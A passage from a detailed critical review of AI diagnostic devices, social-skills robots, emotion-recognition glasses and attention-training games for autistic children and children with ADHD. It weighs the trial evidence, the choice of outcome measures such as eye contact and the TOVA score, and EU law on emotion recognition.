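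*Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool* (Resnik, Lane and Turnacioglu, 2026) reports more recent evidence from a hospital clinic in Washington, DC. Canvas Dx gave a definite answer for 22 of 28 children. It agreed with the specialists on 16 of 17 autistic children and four of five non-autistic ones. The proportion of definite answers is much higher than in the trial, but 28 children are too few to say how accurate the device is. The clinicians also filled in one of the questionnaires that the software used, so the two judgements were not fully independent.

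A third autism device, Neurora, may soon compete with these two products. *K243558*, a page in an online database of FDA decisions, lists it as cleared in October 2026.

### Generative AI and language models

Sohn and colleagues reviewed the use of generative AI in autism assessment. Using a general-purpose language model can remove the usual first step of recruiting a group of diagnosed children. A doctor could describe a child's behaviour to a chatbot and ask whether it fits the criteria for autism. The chatbot's representation of autism would come from the enormous amount of text its developers trained it on, including clinical manuals, parents' blogs and films.

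This may bring in other people's stereotypes. Tang and colleagues cite research showing that models such as ChatGPT assume that autistic people have social difficulties. The assumption is harder to avoid in a diagnosis, because the DSM-5 criteria for autism require social deficits. In *You must not fool yourself*, Ruttenberg (2026) also reviews evidence that language models associate neurodivergence with negative ideas, but he cautions that bias in a model does not prove that clinical tools based on it cause the same amount of harm.

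Researchers can also use a language model to question the diagnostic criteria. In *Large language models deconstruct the clinical intuition behind diagnosing autism* (2025), Stanley, Rabot and colleagues trained a model on more than 4,000 clinical reports to distinguish confirmed from suspected cases of autism, then identified the sentences that most influenced its answers. These mainly described repetitive behaviour, special interests and unusual perception. Social difficulties had less influence. The researchers concluded that the criteria might need revision. Because the model learned from clinicians' decisions, it could show what clinicians pay attention to but not whether they are right.

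### Criticisms of building on diagnosis

In *Automating Autism* (2020), the researcher Os Keyes examined how AI researchers write about autism and found that their descriptions frequently dehumanise autistic people. Keyes argued that the usual approach to AI ethics cannot detect this harm. That approach assesses whether a system distributes its benefits and errors fairly, so it is poorly suited to assessing a system that works equally well for everyone but describes them all as less than full people.

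Cynthia Bennett and Keyes made a related argument in *What Is the Point of Fairness?* (2020), using computer vision for autism diagnosis as one of their two examples. They warned that a fairer diagnostic tool could strengthen medical gatekeepers, the professionals who decide who counts as disabled and who gets help. Even if a classifier were equally accurate for boys and girls, for example, an autistic girl would still have no say in what the diagnosis means or what happens to her afterwards.

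The Canvas Dx trial illustrates the difference between the two questions. Megerian and colleagues compared its performance by sex, ethnicity, income and parental education, and detected no differences. A fairness approach requires this kind of check, but the trial was too small to be conclusive. Of the 20 girls with a positive result, 12 were autistic (60%), compared with 51 of 58 boys (88%). A larger trial could show whether that gap is real, but it would not address Bennett and Keyes's objection to leaving the decision with clinicians in the first place.

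Tang and colleagues add that many diagnostic frameworks lack consensus or explanatory validity. Specialists in the Canvas Dx trial disagreed about a fifth of the children, which supports part of this criticism, but they agreed about the rest, so the category is clearly not arbitrary. The criticism is strongest for children near the diagnostic boundary, for whom both devices also tend to give no clear answer.

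Keyes's criticism applies more to some systems than to others. A tool can flag to a doctor that a child may be autistic without implying that the child is defective. That implication is more likely when the tool's outputs have names such as "social disability", or when its developers describe autism only as a list of things a child fails to do.

### The case for faster diagnosis

Supporters of these devices reply that families need a diagnosis to get help, and that many wait far too long for one. Jones and colleagues report that 80% of parents of autistic children were concerned by the child's second birthday, but the median age at diagnosis in the United States is four to five. Megerian and colleagues report that families may wait up to 18 months after a first screening to see a specialist. The delays are longer for girls, children who are not white, and families who are poor or live in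 rural areas. At the Washington clinic, the wait was more than a year.

The criticism that classifiers strengthen medical gatekeepers may seem remote to these families, who already have to go through those gatekeepers. A parent whose three-year-old cannot speak has good reason to want an appointment sooner. If a device could reliably settle even a third of cases in a family doctor's office, specialists would have more time for the rest.

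The evidence that the devices achieve this is weaker than it first appears. Megerian and colleagues point out that the children with a positive result in their trial were on average 2.8 years old, about a year and a half younger than the national average at diagnosis. But the average age of all the children whom specialists diagnosed as autistic in the same trial was 3.0. Both groups were young mainly because the researchers had recruited young children.

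A faster diagnosis also helps only if something useful follows it. *Medicaid kids with autism are diagnosed at 5* (Wall and Wojcicki, 2026) reports that children on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, wait another 201 days for help after the diagnosis. Wall also co-authored the Canvas Dx trial. A diagnostic device cannot shorten that second wait, and could lengthen it if more children joined the queue. Whether that help is valuable is a separate question, since much of what a diagnosis gives access to in the United States is behavioural therapy.

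States can also address the shortage of specialists without software. *How a Northwestern study changed who can diagnose autism in Illinois* (Lewis, July 2026) reports on a new state law that allows more kinds of professionals to diagnose autism.

Supporters also hope that classifiers will find people whom clinicians overlook. This hope has some basis, because the software uses the same questions for every child and isn't affected by a clinician's tiredness or assumption that autism is a boys' condition. Canvas Dx correctly identified 12 of the 13 autistic girls for whom it gave a definite result. But the researchers knew that these girls were autistic because specialists had diagnosed all 13. The trial therefore shows that the software could help girls who cannot get to a specialist, but provides no evidence about girls whom specialists would miss. A model trained on clinicians' diagnoses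 could easily repeat their mistakes. To find out whether the software detects children whom specialists miss, researchers would have to follow its "false positives" for several years and see how many later received a diagnosis.

### Starting from needs

Transdiagnostic research groups people by their needs or abilities rather than by diagnosis. In a 2022 review, *The transdiagnostic revolution in neurodevelopmental disorders*, Astle, Holmes and colleagues argued that researchers rely too heavily on diagnostic criteria that fit children badly. They thought this made it harder to identify the barriers children face and how best to support them.

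The Canvas Dx trial illustrates how badly diagnostic categories can fit. A quarter of the children had ADHD, and more than half had a language disorder. Canvas Dx gave no definite answer for 79 of the 106 children with ADHD. One response is to build classifiers that handle overlapping conditions better. Princeton Engineering's *Digital screening tool distinguishes autism from ADHD* (2026) describes an autism screening tool that also works for children who have ADHD. Transdiagnostic researchers would instead ask whether a teacher or therapist needs to know the child's diagnostic category.

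Machine learning can work without diagnostic labels. In *Remapping the cognitive and neural profiles of children who struggle at school*, Astle, Bathelt and Holmes (2019) used a neural network to group 530 children by their pattern of results on tests of thinking and learning. Teachers and health professionals had referred the children for problems with attention, memory, language or schoolwork, whether or not they had a diagnosis.

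It found four groups of children: those with broad difficulties, those who had trouble mainly with working memory, those who had trouble with the sounds of words, and those who performed as expected for their age. A child's diagnosis did not predict which group they belonged to. Two children with ADHD might therefore need quite different help with reading, and one of them might need the same help as a child with no diagnosis.

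This approach removes the diagnostic label, but the researchers still judged each child against what was typical for their age, and adults had decided that the children were struggling. The groups also describe test performance rather than what a child wants or finds distressing, and a boy who does well on every test might still need somewhere quiet to eat his lunch.

Developers could combine diagnosis with individual profiles. Canvas Dx already produces a report on a child's strengths and challenges alongside the diagnosis, and a doctor could use it to plan support even when the diagnostic result is indeterminate. But a profile cannot replace a diagnosis while insurers and public services require a diagnosis before paying for help.

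## Systems that train eye contact, emotion reading and social behaviour

Clinicians often recommend social skills training for children they diagnose as autistic. Developers have automated parts of this training with robots, games and smartglasses, which they have tested mainly on autistic children under 13.

### How the training works

Most of these systems repeatedly record the user with a camera and use software to estimate where they are looking, what expression they have or how they are moving. The software compares the estimate with a target the developers chose. A robot, game or pair of glasses then praises the user, gives a hint or asks them to try again.

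DREAM, a European research project that ran from 2014 to 2019, produced one of the best-documented examples. *The DREAM Dataset* (Billing, Belpaeme and colleagues, 2020) describes a therapy table with five cameras and software that estimated the child's gaze, movements and facial expression 25 times a second. The child faced NAO, a small humanoid robot, in sessions that followed the reward-based methods of ABA. NAO gave an instruction, waited for the child to respond, and gave positive feedback if the response matched the expected behaviour. Otherwise the child could try twice more before a therapist stepped in with a prompt.

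The exercises covered imitation, joint attention and turn-taking. In imitation, a child might copy a wave goodbye or, at the hardest level, a meaningless hand movement. In turn-taking, the child earned praise for waiting without touching the screen during the robot's turn. Two therapists still had to attend, one sitting beside the table and the other behind the child to check the software's interpretation and adjust the robot's responses.

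A camera may also measure something cruder than the developers intend. *Improving social skills in children with ASD* (Scassellati, Boccanfuso and colleagues, 2018), a home study, used the direction of a child's head to estimate what the child was attending to. If a boy faced his mother but looked at the lamp behind her, such software would probably record that he was attending to his mother.

### A simple reward for eye contact

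Suppose a robot tells a girl a story and rewards her for eye contact. Let d be the longest time that her gaze rests on the robot's face without a break, and let τ be the minimum time that the developers require. The simplest reward, r, is:

r = 1 if d ≥ τ

r = 0 if d < τ

If τ is two seconds and the camera takes 25 readings a second, the girl earns the reward after 50 readings in a row that place her gaze on the face. The table uses invented figures to show four things she might do.

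| What the girl does | Longest look at the face | r |
|---|---|---|
| Looks at the robot and follows the story | 3 seconds | 1 |
| Looks at the robot, but is so uncomfortable that she loses track of the story | 3 seconds | 1 |
| Looks at the carpet and follows the story | 0.5 seconds | 0 |
| Looks at the carpet and ignores the story | 0.5 seconds | 0 |

The reward depends only on how long the girl looks at the face, not on whether she is listening or how she feels. Lowering the threshold τ would make the reward easier to earn, but she would still get nothing for listening while looking at the carpet.

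The problem is worse if the robot also learns from the reward. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and increasingly chooses those that bring the most reward. If the girl looked up more often when the robot called her name loudly than when it told a joke, the robot would learn to call her name loudly, even if she hated it.

Many real systems reward something other than eye contact. DREAM's robot, for example, praised children for looking at the right object, and the games in the home study by Scassellati and colleagues became harder when a child gave enough correct answers. But researchers often still use eye contact to judge the results. According to The Star's *Robots are teaching autistic children social skills and it's actually working* (2026), the DREAM researchers measured engagement by smiling and eye contact. By that measure, a child who listened closely while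 looking at the floor with a still face would have seemed less engaged than one who smiled at the robot but took nothing in.

*Using a socially assistive robot to improve attention in children* (2026) used eye contact as its outcome measure. Four children made more frequent and longer eye contact with a robot than with a human instructor. All four also preferred the sessions with the robot, which is probably a better reason to use it than the increased eye contact.

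### Why developers choose these targets

These systems train joint attention mainly because it helps children learn. If a father looks at a kite and says "kite", a child who follows his gaze can connect the word with the right object. *Evaluating the Utility of Varied Technological Agents to Elicit Social Attention* (Kumazaki, Warren and colleagues, 2018) cites growing evidence that early training improves such skills, and that the improvement partly accounts for later gains in language.

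This is a good reason to help a child notice what other people are attending to, but a child can do that without eye contact. At the easiest level of DREAM's exercises, the robot looked at an object, pointed to it and said "look". At the next level it looked and pointed without speaking, and at the hardest level it only looked. A child who can follow a pointing finger can already learn the word "kite". The hardest level usefully prepares the child for people who give no other clue, but it also leaves all the adapting to the child when the other person could point.

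Developers use robots partly because some autistic children respond to them more readily than to people. Kumazaki and colleagues seated 14 autistic children, aged about three on average, at a table with toys while a simple robot, a lifelike android, a face on a screen and a woman took turns calling "Hey!" The autistic children turned towards the simple robot 40% of the time and towards the woman 26% of the time. The 23 non-autistic children turned towards the simple robot 80% of the time and towards the woman 89% of the time.

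The experiment supports using a simple robot to get some children's attention, but not a lifelike one, because the autistic children responded to the android about as rarely as to the woman. The researchers counted only turns of the head or eyes, so the experiment does not show that the children learn more from a robot. Another autistic child was too frightened by the set-up to finish.

A shortage of therapists is another common reason for these systems. NEJM Clinician, a medical publication, reports that autistic children may wait up to 18 months to start intensive therapies such as ABA. A family could use a robot or a pair of glasses at home during the wait.

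Some researchers also say they are not trying to make children neurotypical. In *Information and communication technologies-based interventions for children with autism spectrum conditions* (Scarcella, Marino and colleagues, 2023), a team with one autistic member acknowledges that many autistic people oppose ABA because it treats their traits as problems to eliminate. They distinguish behaviour-change techniques from the goals people use them for. They write that technology based on positive psychology, which focuses on well-being and strengths, does "not aim to normalize autistic people" but removes barriers to education and communication.

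The distinction between technique and goal is sound, since a robot could use rewards to teach a boy to ask for a break. But it doesn't fit the research that Scarcella and colleagues review. They name regaining social skills as the main goal of these technologies, and the tests they list mostly measure social skills, emotion recognition and autistic traits. Exceptions include a trial of a tablet game with 82 children, which also measured well-being.

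### What the robot trials found

The home study by Scassellati and colleagues is one of the best known, but it had no separate comparison group. Researchers later ran randomised trials. *Efficacy and effectiveness of robot-assisted therapy for autism spectrum disorder* (David, Baxter and colleagues, 2025) reports the clinical results of DREAM. *Pivotal Response Treatment with and without robot-assistance for children with autism* (Van den Berk-Smeekens and colleagues) describes a trial that added a robot to pivotal response treatment, a form of ABA that builds on the child's own motivation. *Engagement Is Not Transfer* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened when families put a robot away.

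| Study | Children | What they did with the robot | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scassellati and colleagues | 12 | Played games at home with a caregiver, 30 minutes a day for a month | The same children before and afterwards |
| David and colleagues, first trial | 69 | Had 12 therapy sessions in a clinic | Conventional therapy |
| David and colleagues, second trial | 63 | Had five sessions with a simpler set-up, suitable for schools and homes | Standard therapy |
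| Van den Berk-Smeekens and colleagues | 73 | Had pivotal response treatment with a NAO robot | The same treatment without the robot, or usual care |
| Meng and colleagues | 40 | Used a consumer robot at home as they liked for eight weeks | Children whose families put the robot away |

In a month-long home study by Scassellati and colleagues, a robot modelled eye contact and led games in which the child worked out how a character felt, or described a rocket for the caregiver to build. To see whether the children had learned anything they could use with people, a researcher played with each child without the robot and scored the child's responses to cues such as their name, a greeting or a shift in the researcher's gaze.

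The nine children with usable results had an average score of 15.7 at the start of the month and 20.9 at the end, so the improvement did appear with a person. Thirty days after the robot was removed, the average had fallen to 18.2, which was not significantly higher than at the start. The sample is too small to show whether about half of the gain lasted or none of it did.

It is also unclear how much the robot contributed. In every session, the child also played with a caregiver for half an hour, which may explain some of the improvement. Scassellati and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the robot's effect from that of the rest of the system.

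In both DREAM trials, David and colleagues found that therapy with a human-supervised robot was equivalent to ordinary treatment by a therapist. Children in the first trial were also more engaged with the robot. These trials are stronger evidence than the home study because the researchers assigned children to the groups at random. However, The Star notes that neither trial had a group without therapy. The trials therefore don't show how much either treatment helped. If both groups improved equally, both treatments may have worked, or the children may have grown older and become used to the test.

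The published descriptions of the clinic trial also differ. Billing and colleagues report 61 children who had eight therapy sessions between the first and last assessments, while David and colleagues report 69 children and 12 sessions.

Billing and colleagues name the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule (ADOS) as the outcome measure. In the ADOS, an examiner plays with a child and scores the child's behaviour. This is a useful check on whether a skill carries over from a robot to a person. But clinicians use the ADOS to diagnose autism, and they score unusual eye contact as part of it. A child could therefore get a better result by looking at the examiner more, without being happier or finding it easier to make friends.

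Byford's *Robot-assisted therapy may help kids with autism* reports that the researchers consulted parents, teachers and children about the design of the trials. We can't tell from this whether a child could have rejected eye contact as a measure of engagement.

**Pivotal response treatment.** Van den Berk-Smeekens and colleagues found no significant difference between their three groups in how many children clinicians judged to have improved overall. But more children in the robot group than in either of the other groups moved to a lower severity category on the ADOS, which was scored by a clinician who did not know which treatment each child had received. The review *Social Humanoid Robots for Children with Autism Spectrum Disorders* mentions only the robot group's advantage in social communication. It omits the overall rating, which is arguably closer to what a parent wants to know.

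Meng and colleagues recruited children aged five to nine who already used Qrobot, a penguin-shaped robot that talks, tells stories and runs quizzes. They randomly assigned half of the families to put it away. After eight weeks, parents reported less anxiety in the children who had kept the robot, with an average questionnaire score of 32.6 compared with 40.2 in the other group. Parents rated the children without the robot higher for social motivation (41.2 compared with 30.2). Those children also did better on a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes, averaging 16.6 correct answers out of 28 compared with 13.3.

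Meng and colleagues conclude that a child can enjoy a robot without becoming more sociable with people. They suggest that a predictable companion lowers anxiety but also gives a child fewer reasons to practise with unpredictable humans. Another possible explanation is that parents changed the family's routine. Of the 18 families who put the robot away and completed the study, 11 reported more shared activities, such as reading or playing outdoors, and nine reported more television or tablet use. Parents also knew which group they were in, which could have influenced their ratings but is less likely to have affected the children's answers on the photograph test.

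The trial does not show that a robot built for training would have the same effect. Qrobot is a general consumer product, and the children did not have to use it with a parent, which Scassellati and colleagues required in their study. It also isn't clear that the children without the robot ended up better off. A boy who becomes calmer but seeks out other people less has gained something, and how to weigh the two changes depends partly on what he wants.

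Other evidence is also mixed. PsyPost's *Robot assisted therapy improves communication in autistic children* reports a small randomised trial in which the robot group improved more than groups with a human therapist or no such training, but the researchers did not check whether the benefits lasted. *Examining joint attention with the use of humanoid robots* describes an earlier comparison of 30 children, who looked longer at a robot than at a person but did no better at joint attention with the robot. In a study of five children, the robot had to give more prompts than the human did.

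Reviewers are more optimistic, although they have few good trials to draw on. Scarcella and colleagues found 14 randomised trials of computer games, tablets and robots published between 2011 and 2022, with 561 participants in total. Eight of the trials used robots, and 12 reported significant improvements. In *Assisted Robots in Therapies for Children with Autism in Early Childhood* (Gómez-Espinosa, Moreno and Pérez-de la Cruz, 2024), only nine of 578 papers met the reviewers' criteria, and they classed only one of those as a randomised trial. They concluded that robots generally improve children's behaviour in the short term. But some toddlers in the one randomised trial got worse at the task, which suggests that robots may not suit every young autistic child.

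### Glasses that name emotions

Researchers at Stanford University built Superpower Glass, an app for Google Glass, which is a pair of glasses with a camera, a small display and a speaker. The app classified the expression of whoever the wearer looked at. According to NEJM Clinician, the glasses then showed a matching emoji and spoke the name of the emotion, though the family could mute the sound. A girl looking at her smiling grandmother might see a smiling emoji and hear "happy".

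The developers trained the classifier on a very large set of face photographs, each labelled with one of eight expressions: happy, sad, angry, afraid, surprised, disgusted, contemptuous or neutral. Families could adjust the software to a person's neutral face and use it to play games, such as one in which a parent acted out an emotion and the child guessed it.

*Exploratory study examining the at-home feasibility of a wearable tool* describes a pilot in which families used the glasses for four to 19 weeks. The children's emotion recognition improved, and 12 of the 14 families said their child made more eye contact. The researchers treated eye contact as a benefit, although the glasses could explain an expression without the child making more eye contact. They also warned that they had no comparison group.

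The randomised trial followed in 2019, with 71 children aged six to 12, of whom 63 were boys. All continued their usual behavioural therapy, and 40 also used the glasses at home for six weeks, in 20-minute sessions four times a week. The children with the glasses improved by about 4.6 points more than the other 31 on the socialisation part of the Vineland Adaptive Behavior Scales, which was the main positive result. *Psychotherapy 2.0*, a systematic review of sensors in psychotherapy, reports this improvement but also no significant effect on the NEPSY-II, a set of tests that includes recognising emotions in faces.

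The glasses were supposed to improve social life by teaching children to read faces, yet the clearest gain was in social behaviour, and the children did not improve significantly on the direct test of reading faces. They may have learned something that the test didn't detect. Spending 80 minutes a week in face-to-face play with their families may also have helped, whatever the glasses displayed. The Vineland relies on caregivers' reports, and the families knew who had the glasses, so parents who had put weeks of work into the sessions may have judged their children more favourably. A comparison group with glasses that recorded video but named no emotions would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

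A higher Vineland score can mean that a child has learned something useful, such as how to join a game. But the scale compares each child with others of the same age, so the study measured progress against what is typical, even though the glasses did not correct the child's own facial expressions.

Google stopped selling Glass in March 2023, so the system lost the hardware it was built for. The Stanford group had meanwhile developed GuessWhat, a charades game for smartphones. A parent holds the phone against their forehead, the child acts out the emotion or object on the screen, and the parent guesses while the phone records the child. Families need no special equipment, and the researchers can use the recordings to train new classifiers on children's faces. However, a girl who acts out anger on request may not look the way she does when she is angry.

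Brain Power, a Massachusetts company, also developed coaching glasses that ran on Google Glass. In *Social Communication Coaching Smartglasses* (Keshav and Salisbury, 2017), the company's staff reported on 21 autistic children and adults who tried them. The study tested only whether people could wear and use the glasses. All 21 caregivers said the user had tolerated the experience, but staff found that two users had not managed to keep the glasses on for one minute. This difference is a reason for caution about trials that rely on a parent's account of how a child felt.

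### Whether a face has one correct reading

A system that names emotions has to treat each expression as having a correct label. The labels on its training photographs may come from the instructions given to an actor or from the opinion of someone who looked at the picture later, so they do not always match what the person felt.

If a father frowns in concentration while reading a recipe, the glasses might signal to his son that he is angry. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, found that adults in urban cultures scowl only about 30% of the time when they are angry, and that people also scowl for other reasons. A classifier that treated a scowl as the sign of anger would therefore miss most anger and label some people angry when they were not.

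The labels can still be useful. Most people can tell a broad smile from a grimace, and a rough hint may help a boy who would otherwise have no idea how to interpret his father's face. The risk is that he learns to trust the label over everything else he knows, such as that his father always frowns when he reads recipes.

Being able to name an emotion may also be of little help in responding to it. One parent in the trial by Meng and colleagues described a boy who answered the robot's questions about emotions accurately, but often seemed confused or indifferent when his younger sister cried. The answer "sad" would get him credit on a test, but at home he also needed to know why she was crying and whether she wanted a hug.

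The labels are even less reliable when the face belongs to an autistic person. In *Can Neurotypical Individuals Read Autistic Facial Expressions?* (2016), Brewer and colleagues asked autistic and non-autistic adults to pose emotions, and found that observers recognised the autistic people's expressions less well. Autistic observers were no better than non-autistic observers at reading these faces, which suggests that autistic people do not share one alternative set of expressions. Adding more autistic faces to the training data might therefore help less than teaching the system how a particular person looks when happy or upset.

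In a training robot, this kind of error affects the user directly. If a boy is enjoying a game but doesn't smile, the software may classify him as bored and start prompting him. If he learns to smile to stop the prompts, the software will record an improvement in his mood, even though only his expression has changed.

The Superpower Glass smartglasses addressed only one side of Milton's double empathy problem, because they interpreted other people's faces for the autistic child but not the child's face for anyone else. Reversing the glasses to interpret the child's face could easily make the misunderstanding worse, since autistic expressions are difficult to read. A parent who wants to know how a child feels may do better to ask, or to learn the child's own signs, such as humming when happy.

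### The EU's ban on emotion recognition

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Lawmakers banned them partly because emotional expression varies between cultures and situations, and even within one person. In other settings, the law allows emotion recognition but generally classes it as high-risk, which places stricter duties on the companies that sell it.

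The ban does not apply to a family that uses emotion-naming glasses at home, but it does apply in schools, where the purpose of the system therefore matters. The medical exception would probably cover a therapist who used a certified medical device to treat an autistic pupil at school. It probably would not cover a teacher who used software to judge whether autistic pupils looked bored, even if the teacher wanted to help them, because better teaching is not a medical purpose. The European Commission's guidelines from February 2025 interpret the exception narrowly and limit therapeutic use to medical devices that carry the EU's CE mark.

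Software that records only where a child is looking does not infer emotion, so a system that simply rewards eye contact is probably outside the ban as well. The law may therefore allow a school to use a robot that rewards a girl for looking at its face, but forbid software that tries to detect when she is upset. This is because lawmakers wanted to protect pupils and employees from unreliable and intrusive judgements about their feelings, and did not set out to decide which behaviour a therapy should reward.

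A pupil may have a medical reason to wear emotion-recognition glasses in class, but the software analyses the faces of classmates who have no such reason. The Act requires organisations that use emotion recognition to inform the people exposed to it, but informing a class of eight-year-olds does not establish whether they object.

The exception also favours products with a medical purpose. An autistic accountant might want glasses that suggest when a client is annoyed. If his employer provided them as an ordinary communication aid, they would probably fall under the ban, but they might be legal as a certified medical device. EU law on medical devices covers products that compensate for a disability as well as those that treat a disease, so the manufacturer would not have to claim that the glasses reduce his autism. It would still need medical certification, even though he may regard the glasses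 as a translation tool.

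## Systems that monitor and correct attention, movement and emotion

Developers of systems for children with ADHD have concentrated on attention. Their best-documented product is EndeavorRx, a video game that doctors in the United States can prescribe. Other systems use a camera or sensor during ordinary activities, such as lessons or meals, to estimate whether someone is concentrating, making repetitive movements or becoming upset. They then prompt that person or alert someone else.

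### How EndeavorRx adapts to the player

In June 2020 the FDA authorised EndeavorRx, a tablet game, for children aged 8 to 12 with ADHD who do poorly on a computerised attention test. Innolitics reproduces the agency's review. The child steers by tilting the tablet and taps targets while ignoring distractors. The game locks after a daily session of about 25 minutes.

The game's developer, Akili, designed it to train children to handle two competing tasks. Players advance by narrowing the gap between their performance on one task alone and on both together, according to *Effectiveness of a digital therapeutic as adjunct to treatment with medication*. For example, a boy might hit 90% of the targets when he only has to tap, but 65% when he also has to steer. If he raises the second figure to 75%, the gap shrinks from 25 points to 15 and he advances. The software keeps adjusting the difficulty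 so that the game stays hard but possible for him.

While he plays, the boy competes only with his own earlier results. Afterwards, the test that Akili used to show that the game worked compares him with other children.

### How the attention test compares children

In the Test of Variables of Attention (TOVA), a child responds to one kind of signal on a screen, the target, and holds back when another appears. *Integrating single-channel EEG neurofeedback into video game-based digital therapeutics for ADHD* explains that the proportion of targets changes between the test's two phases. The software combines measures such as reaction time and consistency into a single score.

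*Two single arm trials of AKL-T01, a digital therapeutic* reports that people without ADHD typically score above zero, the clinical cut-off, and people with ADHD below it. A rise in a child's score therefore means that the child's responses have become more like those of the reference group. Like the eye-tracking scores used for autism, the score does not show why a child did poorly. The child could simply find the test dull.

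The test and the diagnosis also identify different children. Researchers screened 857 children for the main trial, and 482 did not meet the entry criteria, mostly because the TOVA did not show an attention problem. By this measure, many children whose families came forward for an ADHD trial did not have the problem the game is supposed to treat.

### What the randomised trial found

*A novel digital intervention for actively reducing severity of paediatric ADHD (STARS-ADHD)* (Kollins and colleagues, 2020) reports the trial, which Akili funded. Researchers at 20 US institutions randomly assigned 180 children to EndeavorRx and 168 to a digital word game that offered similar rewards but lacked the adaptive software and trained different skills. All the children were off ADHD medication and had a TOVA score of −1.8 or lower.

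After four weeks, the average score had risen by 0.93 points in the EndeavorRx group and 0.03 in the word-game group. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006), but it is small. The standard deviation of the children's changes was about 3.2 points, more than three times the difference between the groups. The best score that allowed entry was −1.8, and a child who started there and improved by the EndeavorRx group's average would still have scored −0.87.

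Parents' and clinicians' ratings did not clearly favour EndeavorRx. The FDA's review found no statistically meaningful difference between the groups on seven rating scales. The review *Game-based digital therapeutics for children and adolescents* found that ratings improved in both groups, although parents in the EndeavorRx group reported a greater improvement in attention. A researcher with no connection to Akili asked in PsychiatryOnline whether the game would change how children get on with family or friends. The authorised label warns that children may not improve in typical symptoms such as hyperactivity.

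A good argument for relying on the TOVA anyway is that expectation seems to have little effect on the score, whereas it can easily affect a parent's rating. The *Supplementary Materials* to a later trial report that in three randomised trials, children who played a word game did not improve on the test. But being less affected by expectation does not make the score relevant to daily life. EndeavorRx and the TOVA both require a child to respond to targets and ignore everything else, so some of the improvement may come from practising a similar task.

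The best evidence of a wider benefit comes from a study of 206 children aged 8 to 14, most of them on stimulant medication. The 71 children whose TOVA scores rose by at least 0.9 points also improved in reading and maths, while the other 129 did not improve significantly in either. This suggests that the score reflects something useful at school. But all the children played EndeavorRx, so the study cannot show that the game caused the gains. A child who was less tired at the second visit might have done better on all three tests.

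The FDA also counted it as a benefit that 34.5% of players across all the studies reached the "normative range" on at least one objective measure of attention. This criterion defines success as typical performance, and it is generous because players had to reach that range on only one measure.

As evidence of the patients' perspective, the agency considered market research with caregivers, doctors and health insurers. In one study, about 90% of caregivers whose children had taken medication said they would ask for a product like this. That is a good reason to offer families an alternative, but it does not show what the children thought. In the study of 206 children, 27 became more easily frustrated, and three of them stopped playing because of it.

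### Later products and trials

Families can still get EndeavorRx on prescription, and EndeavorRx's *Want to fill your prescription?* gives the price as $99 for 30 days. The FDA raised the upper age limit to 17 in December 2023, according to Innolitics. That year, Akili shifted its business towards EndeavorOTC, a version that adults can buy without a prescription.

The drug company Shionogi (2025) announced that Japan had approved EndeavorRide, its version of the game, in February 2025. PR Times' *Shionogi Launches 'ENDEAVORRIDE®' ADHD Digital Treatment App in Japan* (2026) reports that it went on sale in June 2026 for ages 6 to 17, after a trial with 164 children. But in the company's earlier trial, symptoms improved in both the app group and a group with a sham app, with no significant difference between them, according to MedPath's *Phase II Study of SDT-001 in Pediatric Patients with Attention-deficit/Hyperactivity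 Disorder*.

Bao and Yao (2026), in *Efficacy and Safety of a Video Game–Like Digital Therapy Intervention*, report on a similar game in China. Over four weeks, the average TOVA score of 95 children rose from −4.15 to −1.70. This was more than twice the improvement in the American trial, but Bao and Yao had no comparison group, and the parents also received basic training in managing behaviour. Parents' ratings of symptoms also improved, but in the American trial they improved even among children who played the word game.

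The TOVA has become the usual test for such products. The FDA cleared Prismira, an attention game from Lumos Labs, in June 2025, and Innolitics lists the TOVA score as the main measure of the game's effectiveness. A company that wanted to show its game helped people finish their own work would have to choose another measure and would be less certain that the FDA would accept it.

### Inferring attention from the body

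EndeavorRx measures performance in a game, but other systems try to detect attention while a person does something else. A camera can estimate where a student is looking, a sensor in a chair can record posture and fidgeting, and electrodes on the head can measure the brain's electrical activity (EEG). If the student's estimated attention falls below a threshold, the system might buzz, pause the lesson or show a reminder.

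Researchers are still developing such tools for children. CORDIS's *How digital games helped neurodivergent pupils focus* (2026) describes EMPOWER, an EU-funded platform that combines educational games with sensors. In the EEG study mentioned above, researchers added a single-channel reading to a game for children with ADHD and used the TOVA to judge the results.

A system that relies on gaze has to treat looking as paying attention, so it has the same weakness as a robot that rewards eye contact. Its reminders could even cause inattention, because a boy who is listening while he draws in the margin has to stop listening to deal with them.

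There is some evidence that movement and looking away can help. Sarver, Rapport and colleagues (2015), in *Hyperactivity in Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)*, observed 29 boys with ADHD and 23 without during tests of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. More movement was associated with better results in the boys with ADHD and worse results in the boys without it, though the boys with ADHD still did less well overall. A system that learned from boys without ADHD to treat fidgeting as distraction would therefore misjudge boys with ADHD.

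*Gaze aversion as a cognitive load management strategy in autism spectrum disorder and Williams syndrome* (Doherty-Sneddon, Riby and Whittle, 2012) found that autistic children, like children without a diagnosis, looked away from a questioner more when the questions were harder. Looking away may reduce mental load.

These findings make it unsafe to infer attention from posture or gaze alone. A short question about the lesson would be a better check. The findings do not show that every child who fidgets or looks out of the window is listening. Nobody assigned the boys in the first study to move or keep still, so the movement may have accompanied better thinking without causing it.

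Using brain signals avoids the assumption about looking, but it can tie the definition of attention to a particular task. Developers need recordings of an attentive brain to train or calibrate the software, and a convenient way to get them is to record people doing an attention task. The software then classes people as attentive when their brain activity resembles that of someone doing the task, so it might not count a girl absorbed in an idea of her own.

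### Detecting stimming and predicting distress

Wearable devices for autistic people use similar methods to detect repetitive movement or signs of distress. The table shows what such systems do at each step.

| Step | Stimming detector | Distress monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | A sensor records how the wrists or torso move | A wristband records heart rate, sweat and movement |
| Label | An observer marks rocking or hand-flapping on a video | An observer notes when an outburst began |
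| Alert | The software reports that the movement has started | The software warns that an outburst is likely soon |
| Response | A carer ignores the movement, asks about it or stops it | A carer offers a break, removes a cause of stress or restrains the person |

Rhythmic movements are fairly easy to detect. In *Automated Detection of Stereotypical Motor Movements* (2011), Goodwin, Intille and colleagues put motion sensors on six autistic children, and their software identified about 90% of the rocking and hand-flapping that observers had marked. The observers did not label whether a child was happy, anxious or trying to concentrate, so the figure measures only how well the software agreed with them about the movements.

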